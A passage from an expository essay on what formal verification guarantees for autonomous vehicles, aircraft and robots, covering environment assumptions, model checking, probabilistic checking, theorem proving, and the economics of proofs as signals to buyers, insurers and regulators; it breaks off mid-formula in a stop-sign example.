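# What formal verification of autonomous systems guarantees, and who can check it

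## What a proof says, and what the people relying on it do not know

Formal verification uses mathematics, usually with a computer's help, to prove that a model of a system satisfies a written property. Chip designers use it routinely, and *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that apply it. Researchers have since applied it to aircraft, cars, robots and software that contains neural networks, and some developers now offer proofs as a reason to trust their products. Wing presents verification as one approach to "building end-user trust in computing systems". But end users have usually not seen the proof and could not follow it, and the company offering it wants to make a sale.

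The engineers' association IEEE has drawn up a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. The draft, described in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), defines an autonomous system as one that can decide for itself how to react to data or another stimulus, regardless of how much people intervene. The definition covers self-driving cars, drones and care robots, and programs without a body, such as chatbots and software that recommends loans.

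### The form of a guarantee

A verification tool needs three inputs, as Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry set out in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016). One is a model of the system, M: a mathematical description of the states the system can be in and the steps it can take from each. Another is the environment assumption, E, which describes the outside world as the proof takes it to be. The last is the specification, φ, a precise statement of the property to prove. Wing writes the claim that joins them as follows (with P in place of φ):

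E, M ⊨ φ

The symbol ⊨ stands for "satisfies". The formula means that if the environment meets assumption E, every behaviour (one complete run of the system) of model M satisfies property φ. The tool returns yes or no. If the answer is no, it usually also gives a counterexample, which is a run that violates φ. If the answer is yes, some tools also give a record of the proof.

Suppose a developer wants to show that a moving car never comes within one metre of a stationary object. Then φ is that requirement in symbols, and M contains the control program and the equations of the car's motion. E might be the assumption that the sensors detect every stationary object from at least 80 metres away, the brakes work, and the road gives at least a certain grip. If all of this holds, the theorem rules out a violation on any journey, including journeys nobody thought of. On an icy road, E is false because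 there is too little grip, so the theorem is still true but gives no protection.

Much of a proof's value therefore depends on the choice of E. A broad E, which allows more than can really happen, is cautious and has worked for device drivers and for the protocols that keep processor memories consistent. Seshia and colleagues argue that in city traffic a broad E would overwhelm engineers with spurious bug reports, and that it may be impossible even to define all the variables that matter. A narrow E can exclude things that do happen, and *Sciduction* (2012) points out that engineers can miss bugs when they model the environment incorrectly. *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) acknowledges that in some settings it may be impossible to provide a faithful model of the environment. As a partial remedy, Seshia and colleagues proposed having the running system monitor its own assumptions so that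 it at least detects when E has failed, though their early work had extracted suitable assumptions only in simple cases.

Machine learning adds a further assumption. For a learned component, Wing proposes the form D, M ⊨ φ, where D describes the data the component will encounter, including data not yet collected. Wing notes that whoever writes D has to make assumptions about unseen data, probably the same ones used to build the component, so an error in those assumptions can carry over into the proof.

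These results do not yet apply to the car itself. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) stresses that provable guarantees "relate to the model and not the actual system". To apply a result about M to the car, one must also trust the program that checked the proof, the compiler that translates the control program into machine instructions, and the description of the processor that runs them. These make up the trusted base, everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. If the compiler has a fault, the theorem can still hold while the car runs a different program from the one that was verified.

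Writing φ is also difficult. It is far from clear what formula would express "this shape is a human being", so Seshia and colleagues advise engineers to specify the behaviour of the whole vehicle (keep a minimum distance) rather than that of its vision module. Rules for the whole vehicle can still conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example from Singapore's driving handbooks, which suggest leaving a one-metre gap when passing a parked car and forbid crossing a solid double white line. If a badly parked car blocks a narrow lane, a driver cannot pass it and obey both rules. The developer has to decide which rule takes priority, and a customer told only that the car "provably follows the traffic rules" will not know what the developer decided.

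### Proof and testing

A tester runs the system on chosen inputs and checks the results. Each run is evidence about how the system handles that input and, by extrapolation, similar ones. Only tiny systems can be tested on every input. A function that reads a single 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a machine that tried a billion per second would need about 585 years to test them all. A proof covers all of them by reasoning about an arbitrary input.

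Bugs that escape tests often come from how components interact. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving car with three components, each straightforward on its own. A planner generated the path, a safety system braked hard when the car strayed from the path and came too near an obstacle, and a steering controller limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed. On a tight turn into traffic, facing a concrete barrier, the steering could not follow the planned curve and the car headed for the barrier. The safety system then braked, and the lower speed tightened the steering limit, so the car could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. The cause was an unfortunate choice of parameters for the planner's paths rather than the software design as such.

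A test would have found this only if it combined that turn, that speed and that barrier. Model checking, which exhaustively searches the model's behaviours, would also find it, provided that M contained all three components and the steering limit. Separate proofs of the three components could all have succeeded without revealing it.

Unlike a proof, testing exercises the real car, compiler and tyres included, so it can expose a false assumption that the engineers wrote into E. Wing therefore treats testing and simulation as complements to verification.

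The term "formal verification" does not always imply a proof. Seshia and colleagues use it for any technique with some formal ingredient, including simulation that uses best-effort heuristics to search for violations of a formal specification. Such a search is useful, and industry uses it on automotive systems, but failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists. A seller can therefore call a product formally verified, in a sense that some specialists accept, without having proved anything about all of its behaviours.

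### Who relies on the system

Relying parties are the people and institutions that depend on a system, or face its risks, without having built it. Winfield and colleagues distinguish users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Buyers and insurers are also relying parties, because they risk money on a system's quality.

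| Relying party | What they decide | What they would want to learn from a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger or user | Whether to ride, or to let a care robot into the home | Whether the property covers injury to them in ordinary use |
| Buyer, such as a taxi fleet or hospital | Whether to buy, and at what price | Whether the assumptions fit their own roads or wards |
| Insurer | Whether to offer cover, and at what premium | How often the assumptions fail, and what a failure costs |
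| Regulator or certifier | Whether to license the system | Whether the proof is valid and how much of the product it covers |
| Bystander | Whether to share a road with it, often without a real choice | Whether the property protects people outside the vehicle |
| Investigator or court | What caused an accident, and who answers for it | Whether the system or its surroundings departed from the proof's terms |

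The draft standard gives these groups very different information, with the evidence of verification going to experts. At the lowest level, a certifier should see documents showing how the manufacturer verified the system, and at higher levels may need the source code and everything else required to repeat the work. Lawyers can draw on that material after an accident. Users get explanations of what the system is doing and why. For bystanders, the first requirement is only that the system identify itself as a machine. The draft has since become IEEE Standard 7001-2021, and *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* followed its provisions for non-experts, which concern explanation and disclosure, in designing a robot experiment.

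*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) finds no consensus on what makes an AI system trustworthy or on who has the authority to define it, and observes that stakeholders stress particular aspects partly to serve their own interests. A developer that writes its own specification can likewise choose to prove the properties that suit it.

### When the seller knows more

Information asymmetry means that one party to a deal knows more about its quality than the other. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that it can destroy a market in which every trade would have left both sides better off. In Akerlof's model, the quality x of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot see x. At a price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the average quality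 on offer is p/2. The average car is worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer. That is less than the price, whatever the price is, so nobody trades.

In a simple example, half the autonomous systems on a market are worth 100 to a buyer and half are worth 40. Buyers cannot tell which is which, so they pay the average, 70. A good system costs 80 to make, so its makers would lose 10 on each sale, and they leave. Only the systems worth 40 remain, and the price falls to 40. Their makers can still profit if each system costs, say, 30 to make. Each good system would have been worth 20 more to its buyer than it cost to make, and that gain is lost. Without any proof, the good makers would have stayed only if they had supplied at least two-thirds of the market, because the average value would then have been at least 80.

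Akerlof listed institutions that counteract the problem. Guarantees move the risk to the seller, licences certify a level of skill, and brand names let a disappointed customer retaliate by buying elsewhere next time. But customers can retaliate only if they find out that the quality was poor. A buyer can judge clothes before paying and wine after drinking it, to use the examples in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter). *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for goods whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use.

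The safety of a self-driving car falls largely into this class. Suppose one make has a serious fault once in 100,000 trips and another once in a million. A passenger who takes 1,000 trips has a 99 per cent chance of meeting no serious fault in the first and a 99.9 per cent chance in the second, so personal experience will rarely show which is safer.

Darby and Karni were mainly concerned with experts who both diagnose a problem and sell the cure. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) attributes fraud in these markets to customers' lack of expertise combined with the savings from buying diagnosis and service together. A developer that writes the specification, proves it and sells the product is in a similar position. Field evidence suggests that sellers do exploit customers' lack of knowledge. Chiu and Karni cite an experiment in Athens in which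 taxi drivers took passengers who seemed not to know the best route on significantly longer detours.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites the folk wisdom that a customer whose mechanic replaces a part should ask to have the old one put in the trunk. The old part is evidence that the mechanic did the work, but only a customer who can read the wear on it will know whether the car needed the work. A buyer who asks for the proof file is in the same situation. A specialist can confirm from the file that the developer proved something, but deciding whether it was the right thing to prove takes a separate judgement.

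Economic models differ on how far competition keeps sellers honest. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, sellers behave honestly if customers are alike, if getting diagnosis and repair from one supplier is much cheaper, and if customers can either verify what they received or hold the seller liable for an inadequate repair. Chiu and Karni let customers differ in their patience and in what a second opinion costs them, and find no equilibrium without fraud, even though sellers in their model are paid only if the repair works. Both results can be right because they rest on different assumptions. Autonomous systems seem closer to Chiu and Karni's model, because the people exposed to them differ greatly in what they can check.

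### A proof as a signal

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) examines how the better-informed side of a market can show its quality. In its example, some workers produce 1 and others 2, and an employer cannot tell them apart. Education to level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a level y* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers stop short of y* if 2 − y* is below 1, so y* must exceed 1. The more productive reach it if 2 − y*/2 is above 1, so y* must be less than 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, even though the education teaches them nothing useful and reveals their productivity only because it costs the less productive more.

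A proof can play the same role as the diploma. Buyers pay 100 for a system with a proof and 40 for one without, so a bad maker who could fake a proof would gain 60. For the proof to separate good makers from bad, faking one must cost more than 60, and producing a real one must cost a good maker less than 20, the difference between 100 and 80. The first condition seems easy to meet, because no amount of money can buy a valid proof of a false statement.

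But a bad maker does not need a valid proof if buyers cannot tell a real one from a claimed one. Suppose that a convincing brochure costs 5. If no buyer can see through it, every bad maker prints one, all systems are sold as "proved", buyers go back to paying 70, and the good makers leave as before. Suppose instead that buyers detect a false claim with probability d and then pay only 40. The expected gain from lying is 60(1 − d) − 5, which is positive until d reaches 11/12, or about 92 per cent. Fines can lower the detection rate needed to deter lying. If a maker caught lying also pays a fine F, lying is unprofitable when 60(1 − d) is less than 5 + dF. If buyers detect half of false claims, any fine above 50 is enough.

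One competent checker who publishes the result can serve every buyer who trusts the checker, so buyers need not each do the detection themselves. Akerlof made the same point about schools, whose certificates help only if the school is credible. In *Signaling to Experts*, Kurlat and Scheuer (2019) study buyers who differ in expertise, and find that some good workers skip the diploma because better-informed firms hire them without it. An airline with its own verification engineers might likewise buy a good system that has no certificate, a choice its passengers could not make for themselves.

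Spence also found equilibria in which everyone acquires the same education because employers expect it, and employers learn nothing from it. A certificate that every vendor held would be just as uninformative. He also found that raising the threshold y* within the range that already sorts people improves the sorting "not one bit" and only uses up resources. The parallel with proofs is limited here, because engineers can use a counterexample found during verification to repair the system. The effort can therefore improve the product as well as advertise it.

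### Five questions

The cheapest deception may not involve a false proof at all. A maker who cannot prove that a car is safe can prove something true that matters little, by assuming a dry and empty road, by modelling a simpler car, or by choosing a weak property. To guard against this, a relying party must be able to answer five questions, or have someone trustworthy answer them:

1. What did the developer prove?
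2. Of which model, and under which assumptions?
3. Is the proof valid?
4. Is the proved system the one that is running?
5. Does the property cover the harm that the relying party fears?

The developer proved only that the car keeps one metre from stationary objects, not that it is safe. Asking about the model and the assumptions reveals how the proof handles ice and that it relies on a sensor range of 80 metres. A fleet operator in a snowy city can then compare both with its own winters.

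Of the questions about a proof, whether it is valid is the one a machine is best suited to check. If the verification tool produces a proof certificate, a record that a small independent program can check, people relying on the proof do not have to take the developer's word that it is valid, though someone still has to trust the checking program. Showing that the running system is the one that was proved takes different evidence, because the compiler, the hardware or any software update since the proof could make the two differ.

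Whether the property covers the harm someone fears depends on who they are. The theorem about stationary objects addresses a passenger who may fear hitting a wall, but not a cyclist who fears being hit from the side, even if the proof is valid and the model is faithful. Verification can only cover properties that someone has written as a formula, and some concerns may never have one. Wing doubts that mathematics can capture every property people want from AI, and gives transparency and ethics as examples.

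## Model checking: searching every behaviour of a model

Model checking proves that a model has a property by searching all the model's possible runs and finding none that violates it. Engineers write the model and the property, and a program does the search. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, compares the skill of choosing what to model and check to the skill of writing good tests or simulations.

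### States, steps and temporal logic

A state is one combination of values for all the variables in a model. A simple model of a vehicle might have three variables. The sensor either detects an obstacle or does not. The controller is in one of three modes (drive, brake or stopped). The link that carries the brake command to the wheels either works or has failed. This model has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 states.

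The model also needs transitions, the rules for moving from one state to the next:

- In drive mode, the controller switches to brake one step after the sensor sees an obstacle.
- In brake mode, the vehicle stops at the next step if the link works. Otherwise it stays in brake mode.
- A stopped vehicle waits until the obstacle has gone and then drives on.
- An obstacle can appear at any step, and it stays at least until the vehicle has stopped.
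- The link can fail or recover at any step.

The rules for the obstacle and the link don't fully determine what happens next, so most states have several possible successors. A model checker follows all of them, whereas a simulation would pick one at random.

Engineers write the property in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change during a run. Its two basic operators are G ("always") and F ("eventually"). G p means that p is true now and at every later step. F p means that p is true now or at some later step. Many papers write □ for G and ◇ for F. The property for the vehicle is

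G(obstacle → F stopped)

or, in words, whenever the sensor sees an obstacle, the vehicle is stopped then or at some later time. The order of the operators matters. G F stopped means that the vehicle keeps coming to a stop, as a bus does, while F G stopped means that at some point it stops for good. Readers can easily confuse the two.

### The search

The checker works in four steps:

1. It negates the property, to get a description of a violation. Here a violation is a run in which an obstacle appears at some point and the vehicle never stops from then on: F(obstacle ∧ G ¬stopped), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".
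2. It starts from the initial state (no obstacle, drive, link works), lists every successor, then the successors of those, and so on until no new states turn up. In this model it reaches 10 of the 12 states. The other two, in which the controller brakes with no obstacle present, can never occur.
3. It looks for a loop that the vehicle could go round forever without stopping while an obstacle is present. The model has finitely many states, so any endless run must come back to a state it has already visited. If a violation exists at all, one exists in the form of a path leading into a loop.
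4. It returns the path and the loop as a counterexample or, if there is none, reports that the property holds.

For a simpler property, such as "the vehicle never brakes without an obstacle", the checker only has to look for one bad state among those the model can reach, and doesn't need to look for loops.

For the vehicle, the search finds this violation:

| Step | Obstacle | Mode | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
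| 0 | no | drive | works |
| 1 | yes | drive | failed |
| 2 | yes | brake | failed |
| 3 and after | yes | brake | failed |

The link fails and never recovers, so the controller commands braking forever and the vehicle never stops. An engineer who sees this can add a second brake circuit or an environment assumption, G F (link works), which means that every failure of the link eventually ends. With this assumption, the checker ignores runs in which the link stays broken, and the property becomes true because the controller stays in brake mode until the link works, as the assumption says it eventually will.

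The second option changes nothing about the vehicle. The developer can now truthfully advertise a proof that the vehicle always stops for obstacles, but the guarantee depends on an unproved claim about the brake link.

The property is also weaker than it sounds, because F sets no deadline. The link may recover after one second or after ten minutes, and the model contains no distances, so it can't distinguish stopping before the obstacle from stopping beyond it. Assuming that the link never stays broken for more than two steps in a row gives a more useful result, that the vehicle stops within four steps of the sensor detecting an obstacle. A passenger would still need to know how long a step lasts and how fast the vehicle is going.

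### Too many states

Twenty components of this size, running side by side, have 12²⁰ joint states, or about 3.8 × 10²¹. A checker that used one byte to record each visited state would need 3.8 billion terabytes. Engineers call this growth the state explosion, and it is the main limit on the method. They have several ways to handle it, and each affects what the final result means.

Symbolic search handles states in sets instead of one at a time. The formula "link 7 has failed" describes half of the 3.8 × 10²¹ states, and the checker can compute the successors of the whole set by manipulating formulas. The result is as strong as a state-by-state search, provided the formulas stay manageable. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) used symbolic search for urban air mobility, translating a decision-making program into the input language of nuXmv, a symbolic checker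 that can also handle whole and real numbers, and therefore models with infinitely many states.

Abstraction simplifies a model by discarding detail, for example by replacing the exact distance to an obstacle with "near" or "far". If the simplified model allows everything that the original can do, then a property that holds for the simplified model also holds for the original. The simplified model may also allow more than the original does, so the checker may raise a false alarm by reporting a run that the original could never produce. Leaving out whole parts of a system is riskier, since a fault may lie in how the omitted part interacts with the rest. *Formal Verification of an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) modelled only some key modules of ICAROUS, a software package for autonomous flight, in the checker SPIN.

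Bounded search checks only runs of up to a fixed number of steps, k. The tool turns the question "is there a violating run of at most k steps?" into one large formula and passes it to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Three steps are enough to find the failed brake link. But if the solver finds no such values, the proof covers only k steps, and a violation could still occur at step k + 1.

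### Proving a probability

The assumption that a brake link always recovers is crude. Manufacturers are more likely to know how often links fail. Probabilistic model checking uses such figures to give each transition a probability. If the next step depends only on the current state and chance, the model is a Markov chain, and the checker can compute the probability that a run satisfies the property.

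Suppose that the link works at any given step with probability 0.9, independently of earlier steps. Let pₖ be the probability that a braking vehicle stops within k steps. It either stops at once or has k − 1 steps left, so

pₖ = 0.9 + 0.1 × pₖ₋₁, with p₀ = 0.

This gives 0.9 for one step, 0.99 for two and 0.999 for three.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose that the link still fails 10 per cent of the time overall, but that after each failure it has a 0.8 probability of failing again at the next step, perhaps because water has got into a connector. The chance of three failures in a row is then 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064, and the probability of stopping within three steps drops from 0.999 to 0.936. Both figures are provably correct for their models, but failure to stop is 64 times as likely in the second, even though the link's average reliability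 is the same.

Published work often assumes independence. *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016) shows that a deliberately restricted type of control program can be modelled as a Markov chain and checked with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. The theorem assumes that sensor events and the results of actions are all independent. A second theorem allows the operator and the physical environment to depend on one another, but only if someone can supply a Markov chain for each.

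In their 2011 technical report *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues used PRISM to check a model of an unmanned aircraft that must turn right when another aircraft approaches head-on. They gave it a sensor that detects such an aircraft 95 per cent of the time. The probability that the unmanned aircraft obeyed the rule throughout a run was 0.867. This is lower than 0.95, presumably because one run can contain several encounters and a single missed detection breaks the rule. If so, the result depends on how often the model generates encounters as well as on the sensor. The model included missed detections but not false alarms, which Webster and colleagues considered less of a problem for this rule.

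Aviation regulators already express safety requirements as probabilities. For example, a single fault that could cause a catastrophe must not do so more than once in 10⁹ flying hours. Model checking can calculate a figure for the whole aircraft from the failure rates of its components, but someone has to measure those rates, and how often failures coincide, precisely enough to support a number that small.

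The arithmetic can also introduce error, because checkers usually approximate the answer in repeated rounds. One paper in RWTH Aachen's *1-2-3 Papers at Formal Methods 2026* presents tools that tighten upper and lower bounds on the true value, so the user knows how far off the answer could be. The tools work on models that include both choices and chance, and they can handle several objectives at once.

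### Checking the decisions of an unmanned aircraft

A real aircraft has far too many states for any of these methods, because its speed, position and attitude vary continuously. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) therefore divides the system into layers. It uses physical tests for the hardware, mathematical analysis and simulation for control systems such as the autopilot, and model checking only for the agent, the program that makes the high-level decisions. Model checking the agent is feasible because the agent rarely uses exact sensor values and usually just receives a message when a threshold has been crossed.

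The agents in this work consist of beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry in the program's database, such as "altitude 1,000", and a plan is a rule that specifies what the program does when a given event occurs and it holds certain beliefs. The researchers use "belief" as a metaphor and do not suggest that the program has a mind.

Checking only the agent changes what can be proved. Engineers would like to prove G ¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, instead prove statements of the form G B ¬bad, where B means "the agent believes". This guarantees that the agent never knowingly chooses something unsafe. They give two reasons for this approach. First, nobody can model the real world precisely, and a proof about the whole world would hide its assumptions in the model's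 code, where users could not find them. Second, in many of their applications, engineers already trust the control system, and the open question is whether the agent decides as a human operator would.

The comparison with a human is somewhat reasonable in aviation, where manufacturers of ordinary aircraft do not have to certify the pilot. But passengers and people on the ground care about whether the aircraft crashes, whatever the agent believed beforehand. An agent whose sensor fails to detect a hillside can satisfy every property of this kind and still fly into the hillside.

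#### Three rules, then twenty-three

The first study of this kind on aircraft dates from 2011. Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, chose three of the Rules of the Air, the British regulations that pilots must follow. Two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right. An aircraft near an aerodrome must make its turns to the left unless told otherwise. No aircraft may taxi without permission. In temporal logic, the head-on rule became

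G(object approaching → direction = right)

The model had four communicating processes: the agent, a sensor unit, a navigation manager and air traffic control. The sensor unit and the navigation manager sent alerts at arbitrary moments, so the checker covered every order in which alerts could arrive. The researchers left out the aircraft's position, its flight controls and the physical world. They avoided rules that mention specific heights or distances, because the model contained neither.

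SPIN verified each rule in milliseconds. The team then rewrote the agent in Gwendolen, a language for programs built from beliefs and plans, and checked it with AJPF, which took minutes to hours. AJPF runs the agent program itself and explores every branch of its execution, so nobody has to build a separate model that might differ from the program. The checker found a realistic mistake that the researchers had planted to test the method. The agent no longer gave collision avoidance priority over navigation, so it turned right to avoid an aircraft and then left again to stay on course.

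The researchers also made the agent more sophisticated. If an approaching aircraft dips its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and turning right could cause the collision that the head-on rule is meant to prevent. The new agent turned left in such cases, which broke the rule as first written, so they changed the property to require a right turn only when the other aircraft intended to turn right or its intention was unknown. This was sensible, since human pilots are also expected to depart from the rules when safety demands it. Both versions of the agent could be described as "verified against the Rules of the Air", although they would turn in opposite directions in the same situation.

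*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) extended the work to 23 properties. Some came from the Rules of the Air and others from interviews with experts about good airmanship, such as checking the fuel before taxiing. The agent took the aircraft through 11 phases of flight, from waiting at the ramp to taxiing in at the destination. The researchers assumed that the sensors were accurate, that the route planner produced safe routes and that the flight control system followed them.

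One property required the agent to eventually delete each fuel reading, because an agent that held two readings might approve a route based on the wrong one. AJPF returned a counterexample after 5 minutes and 41 seconds. The agent received fuel readings at three points in a mission but deleted them at only two. The fault had not appeared in simulated flights because the aircraft always carried enough fuel. After the researchers added the missing deletion, AJPF verified the property by searching 365 states, which took almost two hours.

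#### Putting distance into the model

To check the rule that aircraft must stay at least 500 feet from others, Webster and colleagues needed a model that included positions. They modelled a single encounter in which another aircraft approaches head-on at the same constant height and does not react. Using AJPF, they confirmed that the separation stayed above 500 feet for every sensor range between 16,700 and 20,000 feet, in one-metre steps.

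They then compared the model with a detailed flight simulator. With the longest sensor range, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model and 820 feet in the simulator. The model let the aircraft change heading instantly, whereas the simulated aircraft turned at 0.83 degrees per second. Adding that turn rate reduced the model's figure to 929 feet, still 109 feet more than the simulator's. The rule held in every version, but only because the margin was large. If the first model had shown a closest approach of 700 feet, an error of the same size would have led to a proof of safe separation for an aircraft that came within 400 feet of another.

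Adding physical detail also narrowed the search. The earlier model let an alert arrive at any moment, while the detailed one covered a single kind of encounter. Webster and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and suggest using several models with different levels of detail.

A more recent approach includes the surroundings in the search. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, 2026) models a drone that flies a fixed mission through a bounded three-dimensional space while its battery runs down. Obstacles, no-fly zones and height limits are unknowns. A solver searches for a permitted layout, and a run of the mission in it, that violate the requirements. If such a case exists, the solver returns the layout and the drone's path through it. If none exists, the mission meets the requirements in every layout within the bounds.

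Sampling could not cover every layout, because five one-cell obstacles can be arranged in a space of 200,000 cells in about 2.7 × 10²⁴ ways. The solver's answer covers them all, but the search is bounded, so the proof does not extend to a sixth obstacle or a longer mission. The model also has the drone move in discrete steps, while a real drone moves continuously.

#### Satellites and cars

Dennis and colleagues applied the agent method to a satellite that has to take up a position in a formation. They wrote their assumptions into the theorem: if every request for a plan eventually produces one, and every plan the satellite executes eventually brings it to the middle of the line, then the agent eventually believes that it is holding that position. Although the theorem assumes that the plans work, it still rules out errors in the agent's own logic, such as losing track of a goal. Model checking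 revealed faults of this kind that simulation and hardware tests had missed. The agent lacked plans for some rapid sequences of events, such as a thruster breaking again just after a repair.

The run times show how quickly the search grows. The satellite results come from a laptop of the early 2010s.

| Agent and property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite, no thruster can fail: reaches its position | 33 | 10 s |
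| Satellite, only one thruster can fail and repairs work: reaches its position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Satellite, any of three thrusters can fail: reaches its position or detects a broken thruster | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Lead satellite, directing four others from a square into a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |
| Aircraft: deletes every fuel reading (corrected version) | 365 | 1 h 58 min 46 s |

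The number of states does not predict how long the search takes, because some agents do a lot of computation between states. Dennis and colleagues call the technique very slow. They wanted to prove that the satellite reaches its position even if all three thrusters can fail, as long as repairs work. The search became too large, so they proved it for one thruster.

Dennis and colleagues checked an adaptive cruise control agent for cars. It accelerates only when it believes the distance to the car in front is safe, and changes lane only when it believes the move is safe. The checker tried every combination of inputs, including the driver braking and accelerating at the same time. The formula for a safe distance came from other researchers, who had proved that it prevents collisions. Dennis and colleagues assumed the car calculates it correctly.

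### What these results tell an outsider

A specialist can find out exactly what the developers proved, because the researchers print each formula next to the rule it represents. A short description in English is much less exact. The Rules of the Air run to about 15,000 words, and *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) judges it impractical to formalise them all, partly because some passages are ambiguous. Even formalising every rule would not be enough. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) calls this type of analysis "necessary, though not sufficient" for confidence in autonomous aircraft.

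Meaning can also be lost between a rule and its formula. In the 2014 study, three rules about avoiding other aircraft became the same formula: if the agent believes that there is an intruder, it eventually believes that it has switched to its emergency-avoidance phase. One of the three rules required the commander to take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision. The researchers argue that switching phase is all this agent can do, which is fair, but the formula sets no deadline for the switch. The 2011 technical report also prints the agent's version of the taxi rule with a stray "not", so that an aircraft may taxi only if it does not believe that it has clearance. The conference paper prints the rule correctly, but a reader must know the notation to notice the difference.

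Dennis and colleagues present their model and its assumptions in the way most helpful to outsiders. In another of their examples, a rescue robot searches a grid of nine squares, and the theorem states the condition that the trapped person does not move. A rescue service can see when that condition fails without knowing formal logic. Other assumptions are not in the formula. In the satellite model, for instance, inputs change only when the agent acts, because the researchers treated reasoning as instantaneous to keep the search small. A buyer would have to read the description of the model to find that out.

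Almost all of these proofs also assume that perception works. This is a large assumption for a car or drone that recognises objects with a neural network because, as Luckcuck notes, such components are much harder to inspect and verify than programs made of explicit rules. The proofs don't show how often each assumption fails, but a fleet operator could ask the sensor supplier.

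## Theorem proving: deriving safety from stated assumptions

Model checking works by search, which is difficult when a car's speed and position can take infinitely many values. In theorem proving, engineers instead write down steps that lead from the assumptions to the property, each following from earlier ones by a rule of logic. One proof can cover every speed, every distance and a journey of any length, but someone has to find it.

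### Proof by invariant

Most safety proofs rest on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the system preserves. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, use the example of a water tank that holds m litres. A controller measures the level x at least once every ε seconds and then sets the inflow, which may be at most (m − x)/ε litres per second. To prove that the tank never overflows, take "the level is at most m" as the invariant and check three things:

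1. The tank starts with at most m litres in it.
2. Each control cycle preserves the invariant. A cycle lasts at most ε seconds, so it adds at most ε × (m − x)/ε = m − x litres, which is exactly the space left.
3. The invariant implies the property. Here the two are the same.

If the invariant holds at the start and each cycle preserves it, it still holds after a million cycles.

The safety property is often too weak to serve as the invariant. A car one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 20 m/s has not hit the wall, but it will within a tenth of a second. The proof needs a stronger condition, such as "the car can still stop in time", and much of the work goes into finding it.

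Long proofs are easy to get wrong, so people write them in a proof assistant, a program that accepts a step only if one of its built-in rules permits it. A user can suggest an invariant, then either let the program search for the remaining steps or enter them by hand. The same rules apply whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. If the invariant is wrong, the program will reject at least one step, and the theorem will stay unproved.

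### A logic for software and motion

A car's software makes decisions at separate moments, while the car itself moves continuously. Researchers call such a mixture a hybrid system. Differential dynamic logic, which Platzer (2019) summarises in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes hybrid systems as short programs:

- x := 5 sets x to 5.
- x′ = v lets x change continuously at the rate v.
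- α ∪ β runs either program α or program β, and leaves open which.
- ?Q lets a run continue only if condition Q is true.
- A star after a program repeats it any number of times.

The formula [α]P means that P is true after every run of α. A safety theorem usually has the form A → [α]P, which means that if A is true at the start, P is true after every run of α.

The rules of the logic break a program into smaller parts. To prove [α ∪ β]P, for example, one proves [α]P and [β]P separately. For a loop, one supplies an invariant and proves the same three things as for the water tank. These steps leave only arithmetic, which a computer can in principle settle, although the time needed can grow extremely fast.

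Writing a claim this way can expose missing assumptions. Platzer's example is the claim that a ball released at height H never bounces above H. The first formula is false because it also covers a ball thrown upwards. Platzer then adds the assumptions that the ball starts at rest and that gravity pulls it down. He also assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces, to keep the algebra short.

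KeYmaera X is a proof assistant for this logic. The part that must be correct for its theorems to be valid has fewer than 2,000 lines of code, and a bug elsewhere, such as in the search or the user interface, cannot make it accept a false theorem. But KeYmaera X passes the arithmetic to one of two outside programs, Mathematica or Z3, which must normally be correct too. Platzer describes a way to check their answers for some problems, but it is practical only up to medium complexity. Researchers have used KeYmaera X and related tools on trains and aircraft, and *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) also lists ground vehicles and surgical robots.

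### A car that must stop

Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a small model of a car approaching a stop sign. The car is at position x with speed v, and the sign is at m. The car can brake at b or accelerate at A, and its controller makes a new choice at least every ε seconds. The theorem is:

```
v² ≤ 2b(m − x)  ∧  v ≥ 0  ∧  A ≥ 0  ∧  b > 0   →
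[ {
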